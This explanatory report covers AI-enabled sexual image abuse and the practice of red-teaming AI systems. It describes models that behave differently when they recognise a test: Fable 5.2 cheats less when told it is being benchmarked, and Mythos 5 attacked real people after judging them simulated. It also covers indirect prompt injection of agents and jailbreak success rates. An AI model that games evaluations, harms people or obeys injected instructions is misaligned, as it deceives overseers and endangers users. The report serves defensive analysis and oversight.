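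A third group, AI Forensics, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly.

Users asked for the edits in public posts, and xAI's product made roughly 190 sexualised images a minute, too many to be the work of a few experts defeating a strong filter. Other companies were already running classifiers on finished pictures, so the episode is better evidence of what xAI chose to block than of the limits of classifiers.

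X limited Grok's image feature to paying users on 9 January. This probably reduced the number of images, and it makes users easier to identify, but it doesn't stop anyone willing to pay. On 14 January X added technical restrictions on edits that undress people. X said Grok would stop making these edits where they are illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). A rule based on the user's location gives weak protection, because a picture made in one country can humiliate someone in another.

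The restrictions also left open another way to reach the same model. About a week later, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people.

On 12 January, Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act, which requires proportionate measures against illegal content. By then, Grok had already made nearly all of the images in these estimates. On 15 January, Ofcom welcomed the new restrictions but kept the investigation open. Britain's data protection regulator also began an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

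### What the child abuse figures count

NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child exploitation from companies and the public. It counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025. Most of the reports concern something other than AI-generated abuse images, so the 85-fold increase in two years does not measure the growth in those images.

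| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | more than 200,000 |
| A user used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no text prompt in the report | more than 145,000 |
| A user tried to generate abuse images from an uploaded file and a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
| A company found abuse images in training data | more than 12,000 |
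| A user generated or possessed AI-made abuse images | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation by chat | more than 3,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the reports are known to concern people who made or had AI-generated abuse images, though the unclear reports may include many more such cases. The 30,000 reported attempts are partly good news, because someone detected them. A company that starts checking uploads will report more abuse even if its users' behavior doesn't change, so this count can rise because a safeguard has improved.

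One company's reports can also make up most of the total. An earlier version of NCMEC's page gave 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, but 1.1 million of them came from Amazon's AI services and contained no information that anyone could act on. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call* (2025) counted 440,419 reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 6,835 a year earlier. That is about as high as the figure NCMEC now gives for the whole year, so it probably included many of Amazon's reports. The US also widened companies' legal duty to report through the REPORT Act, and Our Rescue's *Children at Risk* (2025) says NCMEC attributed much of the rise in its reports that year to this law.

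The IWF's numbers are smaller but more specific, because its analysts check each file against the legal definition. The table combines several IWF announcements with the 2026 image count from bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). The 2024 image count is calculated from the IWF's published totals.

| | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
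| Reports containing realistic AI abuse material | 193 | 491 | – |
| AI-generated still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Reports from children who believed an image of them was fake | – | 397 | 420 |

AI abuse material in 2025 rose 154%, fell by a third or rose more than 260-fold, depending on the table row. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a 14% rise by adding images and videos together. The jump in still images in 2026 is partly a recovery from a low year, although the new rate is still about 1.8 times that of 2024. The number of images can also exceed the number of victims, since one person can generate a large set showing the same child.

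The reports from children are useful because they don't depend on how carefully a company scans its users' files. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026) shows that they came in at about twice the 2025 rate. Reports that analysts confirmed as showing illegal material rose slightly faster, from 221 in all of 2025 to 268 in six months. But Report Remove began asking only in 2025 whether an image was fake, some of the fakes were made with ordinary editing software, and more children may have heard of the service. The evidence favours a real increase in abuse, but its size is unknown.

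NCMEC knows of more than 275 children directly victimised with AI-generated abuse images in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases the offender was someone in the child's life. Even a precise count would not measure the effect of safeguards, because it would not include the images they prevented.

### Why testers can't simply try

Red-teaming for this kind of abuse may itself produce illegal images. A tester can safely count how many prohibited prompts a filter refuses, but finding out what happens when the filter misses one requires letting the model generate the image.

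Testers therefore use stand-ins, such as checking whether a model can make sexual pictures of invented adults. If it can't, it probably can't make them of children either. But if a service allows adult pornography, testers learn little from this test about how reliably it recognises a child. They can also try a classifier on legal pictures, but they may miss faults that appear only with illegal ones.

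The British minister Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the law blocked companies from testing whether their models could produce this material, or exposed them to serious legal risk if they tried. Companies therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed or check whether a repair had worked.

The government responded with an amendment to what became the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations giving authorised testers a defence against specified offences. An earlier draft covered only tools for generating child abuse images. The amendment also covers sexual images made without consent, extreme pornography and other help with child abuse, such as advice on grooming. MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) names the IWF as a possible tester.

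The UK's Crime and Policing Act became law in April 2026, but its provisions start on different dates (Dave, 2026, *What does the Crime and Policing Act 2026 mean for schools*). Its defence for testing also depends on regulations, so the Act alone doesn't make a test legal. A separate part of the Act creates an offence covering AI models optimised to make child abuse images, but such models were not yet illegal in May, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

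The defence should help a company that wants to find its own faults. As Hanson describes it, the defence permits tests but doesn't require them. The IWF is asking for a requirement that companies evaluate their models before release. A British defence also doesn't protect a red team working under another country's law.

### Nudification services

Some companies do not want to prevent this abuse. "Nudification" websites and apps are made to show people in photographs as naked, and many also turn a photograph into an explicit video. The ten most visited sites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

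Indicator, which published that article, tested ten sites by uploading a realistic AI-generated photograph, to avoid using one of a real person. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The main protection seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent, which users can get past by lying.

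Better classifiers at large AI companies would do little about these sites. At least two of them sent photographs to a model they identified as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. An operator can run that model without its safeguards.

The sites do depend on larger companies in other ways. Indicator found that they used services from Google and Cloudflare, which helps websites stay online, and that Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) says the charity also found AI abuse material in advertisements on mainstream social media. Platforms can review advertisements before anyone sees them, so these are failures of ordinary moderation as much as of AI safeguards.

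Politicians are among the targets. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked four men and 46 women, about one in six of the female members, to sexual deepfakes. This measure is broad because it includes pages that only put a member's portrait next to a link to a nudification tool, and search results whose images may no longer exist or may never have existed. The researchers found manipulated sexual images online for eight members, all women.

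Shultz and colleagues criticise EU rules for applying only after harm is done and for relying on victims to find and report the images. The largest platforms have the strictest duties, but most of the material is on small sites, often outside the EU. They want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and search engines to share responsibility for cutting off the services.

### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or sound of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

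The EU ban also applies to services that weren't built for this purpose. The political agreement behind it covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026). *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable measures. A general image generator that behaved as Grok did in January could therefore break the law too.

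On the first day of the EU's ban on AI "nudification", Indicator could still open nine of the ten largest sites from Germany and Italy. The only one that seemed to be gone was subject to Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One morning is too short a time to judge enforcement, but the operators had four months' notice, since the amendment containing the ban entered into force on 27 July.

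The European Commission started with the companies that lead users to nudification services. In *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, it announced formal questions to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta about how they keep these apps from spreading. These companies have offices and revenue in the EU, so regulators can reach them more easily than an anonymous website. Removing an app from a store would not close its website, but fewer people might come across the service.

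If a site claims that it blocks photographs of real people who haven't consented, regulators, like other testers, can't disprove this by uploading an invented face. Indicator suggests giving regulators full access to how the services process uploads, or creating a legal way to test them with photographs that real people have donated for the purpose.

### Why a watermark gives a victim little protection

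A watermark can help only after someone has made the image, and the operator of a nudification site has little reason to add one. Many fakes also spread through private messages, where no platform reads the mark or shows a label. Where a mark does survive, it can help a victim convince a school or an employer that a picture is fake, but it doesn't remove the copies other people have. NCMEC describes offenders who make an explicit fake of a child and use it for blackmail, a threat that can work even if everyone would know the image was fake.

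EU law reflects this difference. The duty to mark AI output began to apply to older systems on the same day as the ban, but Jarovsky notes that the maximum fine for breaking the marking duty is less than half the maximum for breaking the ban. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that removing such content afterwards, or being transparent about it, "is not nearly enough".

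Watermarks may be more useful to investigators than to victims, because police need to know quickly whether a picture shows a child who is being abused now. NCMEC's staff classed more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received from 2023 to 2025 as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in reports had flagged only about 11,000. Companies could flag more of these files if they checked for watermarks before reporting them. But offenders also use AI to alter photographs of real abuse, so a watermark on a file doesn't prove that no child was harmed in making it.

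## How do developers red-team their systems, and what do they find?

The law limits how far testers can go in checking whether a system will generate child abuse images. For most other harms, they can attack the system and examine its output.

### The steps of an exercise

A red team begins by choosing a harm and the person who might cause it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes the work of Microsoft's team, recommends starting from the damage and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it, because the findings are then more likely to matter outside the laboratory. The person doesn't have to be hostile, and one of CSET's examples is an ordinary user who relies on a chatbot's false legal advice and gets into trouble in court.

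Another of its examples is a company's AI assistant that can read and send emails and see private data. An attacker sends it an email with hidden instructions, and the testers check whether the assistant obeys and sends the data out. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection because the instructions come from material the model reads, not from its user. The plan should also say what a good result would be, which in this case is that the assistant ignores the instructions and alerts a human.

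The company then needs people who can attack the system and judge the results. For the email assistant, security engineers may be able to do both, but questions about biological weapons require biologists. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent in 2025, 16 researchers with relevant doctorates made 110 attempts, according to VentureBeat, and 16 of them exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds.

Next, the company decides how much time the testers get and what they can see. They may see only what a customer sees, or they may also read the safety policy, the model's private reasoning and the classifiers' decisions. Testers with more access usually find faults faster, but their results are less useful for estimating how long an outsider would need.

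Most teams attack their systems both by hand and with software. People are better at thinking of new attacks, while software can try thousands of variations. Software can also repeat the same request many times, which is useful because a model may refuse it once and answer it the next time. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to one specialised chip running for 80 years. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better.

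A person or an AI model then has to grade the answers. CSET surveyed 18 tools that can run tests directly on a model. More than half used an AI model for grading, and none had built-in support for human graders. Microsoft's team finds AI graders good enough for simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team relies on experts.

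Graders also have to decide how serious a fault is. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, with five levels from "informational" to "critical". It adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

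If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is rated "informational" whatever the other three scores are. The same jailbreak can therefore be rated less serious later, as other tools become equally capable.

Finally, the developer fixes the fault and the testers attack again. They repeat the old attack to see whether the repair works, and try new ones because a repair can create new faults. Microsoft went through several rounds of this with its Phi-3 models. Its red team only finds the faults, and the product team has to fix them.

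### Who does the testing

The term "red-teaming" covers very different arrangements, and the table shows the main kinds. Feffer and Sinha (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

| Red team | Usual access | Main incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The most, including unreleased models and safety policies | Employees' pay and careers depend on the company that wants to launch |
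| Contracted experts | A test version, sometimes with feedback from the safeguards | A fee, and perhaps another contract |
| Government institute | Whatever the company agrees to, which can be a lot | Public safety, although access depends on the company's cooperation |
| Paid bounty | Often close to what a customer has | Payment for each finding that meets the rules |
| Public contest | A test version, sometimes without the model's name | Prizes and a place in the rankings |

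Developers can give government institutes deep access to their systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025. The institute received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the private reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off its system for banning accounts during the tests.

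The two teams met about once a week, and the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to product changes and others to further training of the classifiers. By the end, the institute's experts needed sophisticated methods to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off so many alarms that a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing.

Bounties and contests bring in far more people, but the rules affect what they look for. If a company pays only for universal jailbreaks, as Anthropic did when it tested its Constitutional Classifiers, testers have little reason to report a trick that works on only one dangerous question. Contests that reward the number of successes encourage people to reuse a trick that works.

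### Microsoft's hundred products

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, including standalone models and complete applications such as AI assistants.

In one operation, the team tested a model that accepts images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but its safeguards were much easier to bypass with images. In another, the team combined a language model with speech software to build a system that could run a scam conversation by itself. The team also played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. To check an image generator for gender bias, they ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

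One of the faults had little to do with AI, and a team that tested only the model's answers would have missed it. An application that processed video relied on an outdated software component, which an attacker could have exploited with a malicious file to reach internal systems. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report lessons and five case studies, but they don't report how often attacks succeeded or how many faults remained unfixed. Their work is good evidence of the range of faults in real products, but it can't show whether those products became safer over time.

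### A public contest on AI agents

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a much larger exercise with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The targets were AI agents, models that can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios, which gave the agent rules to follow and simulated tools to use. Participants tried to make 22 models from eight companies break those rules, for instance by revealing another patient's medical records. They didn't know which model they were attacking, and they competed for $171,800 in prizes.

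Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29, at a cost of less than $3 in prize money per success. Every model broke its rules repeatedly in every type of scenario. The overall success rate per session was 12.7%.

| Kind of violation | Direct attack by the user | Attack hidden in material the agent reads |
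|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All kinds | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Hidden attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones. This is worrying because the person using the agent may have done nothing wrong and may never see the hidden instructions.

An AI grader judged each attempt first, and human experts could review appeals. Participants had no reason to appeal when the grader wrongly counted an attempt as a success, so the 62,000 successes may include some that an expert would have rejected. The organisers later used a stricter AI grader to select 4,700 attacks for a benchmark, which they ran against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Models broke the rules in 20–60% of the scenarios after a single try, and most did so in nearly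 100% after ten tries.

These results describe the models of early 2025. Newer models do better, at least against attacks that Gray Swan has already collected. OpenAI reports that in a 2026 test with 1,810 of these attacks, the estimated success rate with 15 tries per scenario was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. The 2025 and 2026 benchmarks used different attacks, so comparing their results gives only a rough measure of progress. Attackers who can adapt to Astra may also succeed more often than a fixed set of attacks.

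### External testing of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, describes tests by four private red-teaming organisations. They had what OpenAI calls grey-box access, meaning they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, but not everything an internal tester could see. Several had worked on earlier OpenAI models and knew the company's policies well.

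A jailbreak counted as a finding only if it got the model to do things that OpenAI's policies prohibit. The testers then measured how much of its ability the jailbroken model retained. For cybersecurity, they used ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model tries to exploit known software flaws.

None of the four outside organisations found a jailbreak that met the criteria, but OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits. The internal searches had access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' exact policies, and one part alone used about 200,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI may also have counted findings that would not have met the outside testers' criteria. It says it is still testing the measures it took against the new jailbreaks.

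The company also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds. None of the known cybersecurity jailbreaks produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. This is good evidence that old faults have not returned, but it doesn't show how many undiscovered ones remain.

OpenAI also used red-teaming in Astra's training. It trains models to resist attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker. In a fixed test without classifiers, Astra safely refused 98.2% of jailbreaks for the most severe biology requests, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI built the test from attacks designed to beat earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had learned to resist more than the attacks it was trained on.

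### What the numbers mean over many tries

A low success rate can still be dangerous if attackers can keep trying. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. Then

chance of at least one success in *n* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each try at an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent tries works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attacks will therefore probably fail at least once against someone who can make that many tries.

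The same formula shows why a test with no successes can't prove that a system is safe. If the true success rate were 0.1%, testers who made 3,000 independent tries would still have a 5% chance of seeing no successes. After 3,000 failures, they can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million similar tries by users would produce about 10,000 successes. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of failed tries, so ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million failed tries.

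Real attempts are not independent. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always works and the others never do. Someone who tries 1,000 prompts chosen at random has a 63% chance of finding one that works, but someone who picks one prompt at random and sends it 1,000 times has only a 0.1% chance. The average success rate is the same in both cases.

Attackers also learn from their failures, and once an attack succeeds they can repeat or share it. In Gray Swan's contest, a single attack template, with only the harmful task changed, worked in 45–58% of the scenarios on three of Google's models and in 33% on two models from other companies. The 62,000 successful attacks therefore reflect fewer than 62,000 separate faults. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on weaker ones, so an attack that succeeds against one company's model can be more likely to succeed against another's.

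For a similar reason, a clean test result can be weaker evidence than the number of tries suggests. If 3,000 tries are all variations on 30 ideas, and all versions of each idea succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect tested only 30 things. Even if all of them fail, the testers can rule out only that more than about 10% of such ideas work.

Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. Providers may ban an account after a few suspicious attempts, so an attacker may never get 1,000 tries. Failures may also be concentrated in a few scenarios. If Astra were equally likely to fail on every try in every scenario, the 8.5% attack success rate after 15 tries would rise to about 45% after 100. It would rise much less if some scenarios were easy to attack and the rest almost impossible.

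Measuring the effect of repeated attempts is therefore better than calculating it from the result of one. OpenAI does this in some of its tests by letting an automated attacker adapt over several turns of conversation. If the attacker is allowed *n* attempts, the model passes only if none of them produces unsafe help.

### One fault, from discovery to retest

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after internal and external red teams had tested its cybersecurity safeguards. Within days, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what happened next.

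The Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

To find out how serious the bypass was, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. Fable 5's classifiers block some requests of this kind as a safety margin, because a few could be harmful.

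Anthropic's later severity scale rates a jailbreak as only "informational" if it gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone with access to the other models and the Amazon report could check it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports another case that month, in which a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Without a common standard, people can rate the same result as a serious fault or as no fault at all.

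Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. In Anthropic's retest, the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. Users regained access on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the repair as a single filter aimed at one technique.

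The retest shows that this repair worked against the attack it was built for, but it provides much less evidence about variations on that attack. Even with a 1% failure rate, someone who made 100 independent tries would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, although Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how much more often.

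Faults in ordinary software can be easier to repair. In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's experts first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then combined them with an attack on the AI model and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A company can usually fix such flaws without refusing anyone's requests, whereas Anthropic's classifier has to distinguish attackers from programmers who ask for almost the same thing.

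## What does red-teaming miss, and do its findings lead to fixes?

Internal and external red teams tested Claude Fable 5, and researchers at Amazon still found a way around its safeguards within days of the launch. No test finds every fault, but a developer who knows which kinds testers tend to miss can look for them in other ways. The faults that testers do find stay dangerous until somebody fixes them.

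### One name for many exercises

Feffer and Sinha argue that "red-teaming" covers practices too varied to base rules on. With three colleagues, they compared 104 research papers and six exercises that organisers had described publicly. In five, companies tested their own models, including GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The sixth took place at DEF CON, a hacker conference. For each exercise, the researchers asked what the testers attacked, which harms they looked for, what resources they had and what the developer did with the results, and many of the answers depended on who did the testing.

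| Testers | Time or resources | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen experts | Six to seven months in two exercises | Harms outside their own fields |
| Crowd workers and visitors to an event | About 30–50 minutes per task | Harms that take a long time to trigger |
| Language models | Limited by computing power and the number of prompts | Harms that the grading classifier doesn't recognise |

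Some crowd workers kept attacking the same subject because it was easy to get harmful answers there. Only three of the six organisers published examples of harmful answers, and only one released a full set of 38,961 attacks. Developers often gave too little detail about their fixes for outsiders to tell whether they had worked.

This variety is a problem for lawmakers. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, mentioned red-teaming eight times, but its definition left open who should do the testing, for how long, and what should follow from the results. Half an hour of crowd work and six months of expert work could both count. Feffer and Sinha also cite a survey in which 98% of respondents from leading AI laboratories agreed that developers should hire outside red teams before releasing powerful models, though the respondents may have had quite different exercises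 in mind.

Disclosure has improved since then. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stated how many outside organisations had tested the model, what they could see and what counted as a finding. Anthropic's draft severity scale is a step towards a common way of describing faults. The EU has a code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, separate from its code on marking. It requires evaluations of high scientific and technical rigour, according to Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. But companies still set their own criteria for a finding, so readers cannot usefully compare their counts.

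### Harms outside the plan

Testers mostly find the harms they set out to look for. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do for *Organization Matters*. One had checked whether a government chatbot would repeat any of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms. Another was on a four-person team at a social media company, where each member had a set of keywords to watch and meetings covered only those words.

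Tests like these can catch a banned word, but they will miss a false storm warning in ordinary language. A third participant learned from a user survey that older people who had once received such false information were unlikely to trust the technology again.

Researchers also concentrate on some harms more than others. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and Sinha reviewed, 69 dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as leaks of private data.

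Testers can also overlook harms because they differ from the product's users. One company asked psychologists to help with a therapy chatbot that used standard questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but users felt confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot sent them, and many lost patience with the long ones. The people Ren and colleagues interviewed had an average age of 26, and only two were women. They gave vague and inconsistent answers when asked whom they were trying to protect.

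### Short tests, later changes and connected products

A short test misses the faults that take longest to find. In Anthropic's week-long public challenge in 2025, nobody got through all eight questions until the sixth day, so a five-day challenge would have ended before anyone succeeded.

Several lawsuits accuse OpenAI of cutting its tests short. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Sam Altman overruled the safety team to release GPT-4o and compressed months of safety testing into one week. It quotes an unnamed employee: "We basically failed at the process." Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family in another case, told Time that OpenAI had wanted to beat Google's Gemini. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Even if the allegation is true, running the same tests for longer might not have revealed the harms in these lawsuits,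 because that depends on what the testers were looking for.

A red team's results also cover only the version it tested. OpenAI tested GPT-4o before its release in May 2024, but the version that flattered users and encouraged self-harm was an update from April 2025. A developer can change a model's behaviour by rewriting its instructions, too.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's rules on self-harm in the months before his death. They say ChatGPT used to refuse such conversations but began trying to comfort and engage him instead, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. OpenAI declined to comment on the specifics but said it continuously refines its systems to protect users better.

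Other faults lie in the equipment and software around the model. One tester told Ren and colleagues about a weather product whose underlying system the team had accessed, which let them pause the sensors linked to the AI. Testers who only read the model's answers would not have found this fault.

### Harm that builds up over weeks

Most red-teaming looks for prohibited answers. The Raine case raises the question of whether such tests can find harm that develops over months of conversation.

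According to Fortune (2025), Raine mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. Tech Policy Press reports that the parents' complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation model gave a self-harm risk score of 0% to a picture he uploaded on the day he died. If so, the classifier scored the picture without the context of his conversations.

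OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It argued in a court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told ChatGPT that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it.

Both sides' figures could be accurate. A grader who read those hundred replies one at a time might pass every one, while the parents object to the conversations as a whole. The number of times ChatGPT mentioned suicide doesn't prove harm by itself, because a reply that urges someone to call a helpline may also mention it.

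OpenAI's own tests suggest that single prompts are a poor guide to long conversations. PPC Land reports that the lawsuit cites figures from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, in which GPT-4o identified self-harm content in 100% of single-prompt tests but only 73.5% of tests with longer conversations. Those conversations may also have been harder in other ways. Still, a developer who ran only the single-prompt tests would have seen a perfect score, and OpenAI published the 73.5% figure more than a year after releasing GPT-4o. OpenAI says GPT-5 made significant progress in reducing flattery and emotional reliance.

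In October 2026, eight state attorneys general made similar claims in separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The attorneys general allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

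Longer tests would help. Microsoft's testers have already played users in distress, and a developer could extend such a test over several weeks and have clinicians judge the whole record. But a tester playing a role does not become lonelier or more dependent on the chatbot, and nobody could ethically recruit people at risk of suicide to find out whether the chatbot makes them worse. To find this kind of harm, a company also has to study what happens to its real users.

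### Models that recognise a test

Test results are useful only if a model behaves in much the same way when nobody is testing it. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. Both results appear in the institute's report of 2 December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. In its summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute argues that this makes oversight during use more important, because developers can't yet guarantee that a model will behave as intended.

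A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic looked for signs inside Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had influenced a choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

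Test awareness can make a model's results look better or worse than its real behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, tests that Fable 5.2 recognises will make it seem more honest than it is.

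OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true aim changed its results substantially, and telling it a false aim changed them substantially in the other direction. The models that most often guessed the aim wrongly had the largest gaps.

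A model can also mistake reality for a test. During one of the UK institute's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend taking bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

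A red-team test is therefore more informative when the model fails than when it passes. Testers who obtain a prohibited answer have shown that the model can give one, whether or not it detected signs of a test, but a clean result may show only how the model behaves when it does detect them. Under the EU's code for general-purpose models, developers should minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. That margin is hard to choose because the size and even the direction of the error differ from model to model.

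### What organisations do with a finding

Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described red-teaming that began only after engineers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. A serious flaw found that late causes delays and expensive rework, so managers have a reason not to want to hear about it.

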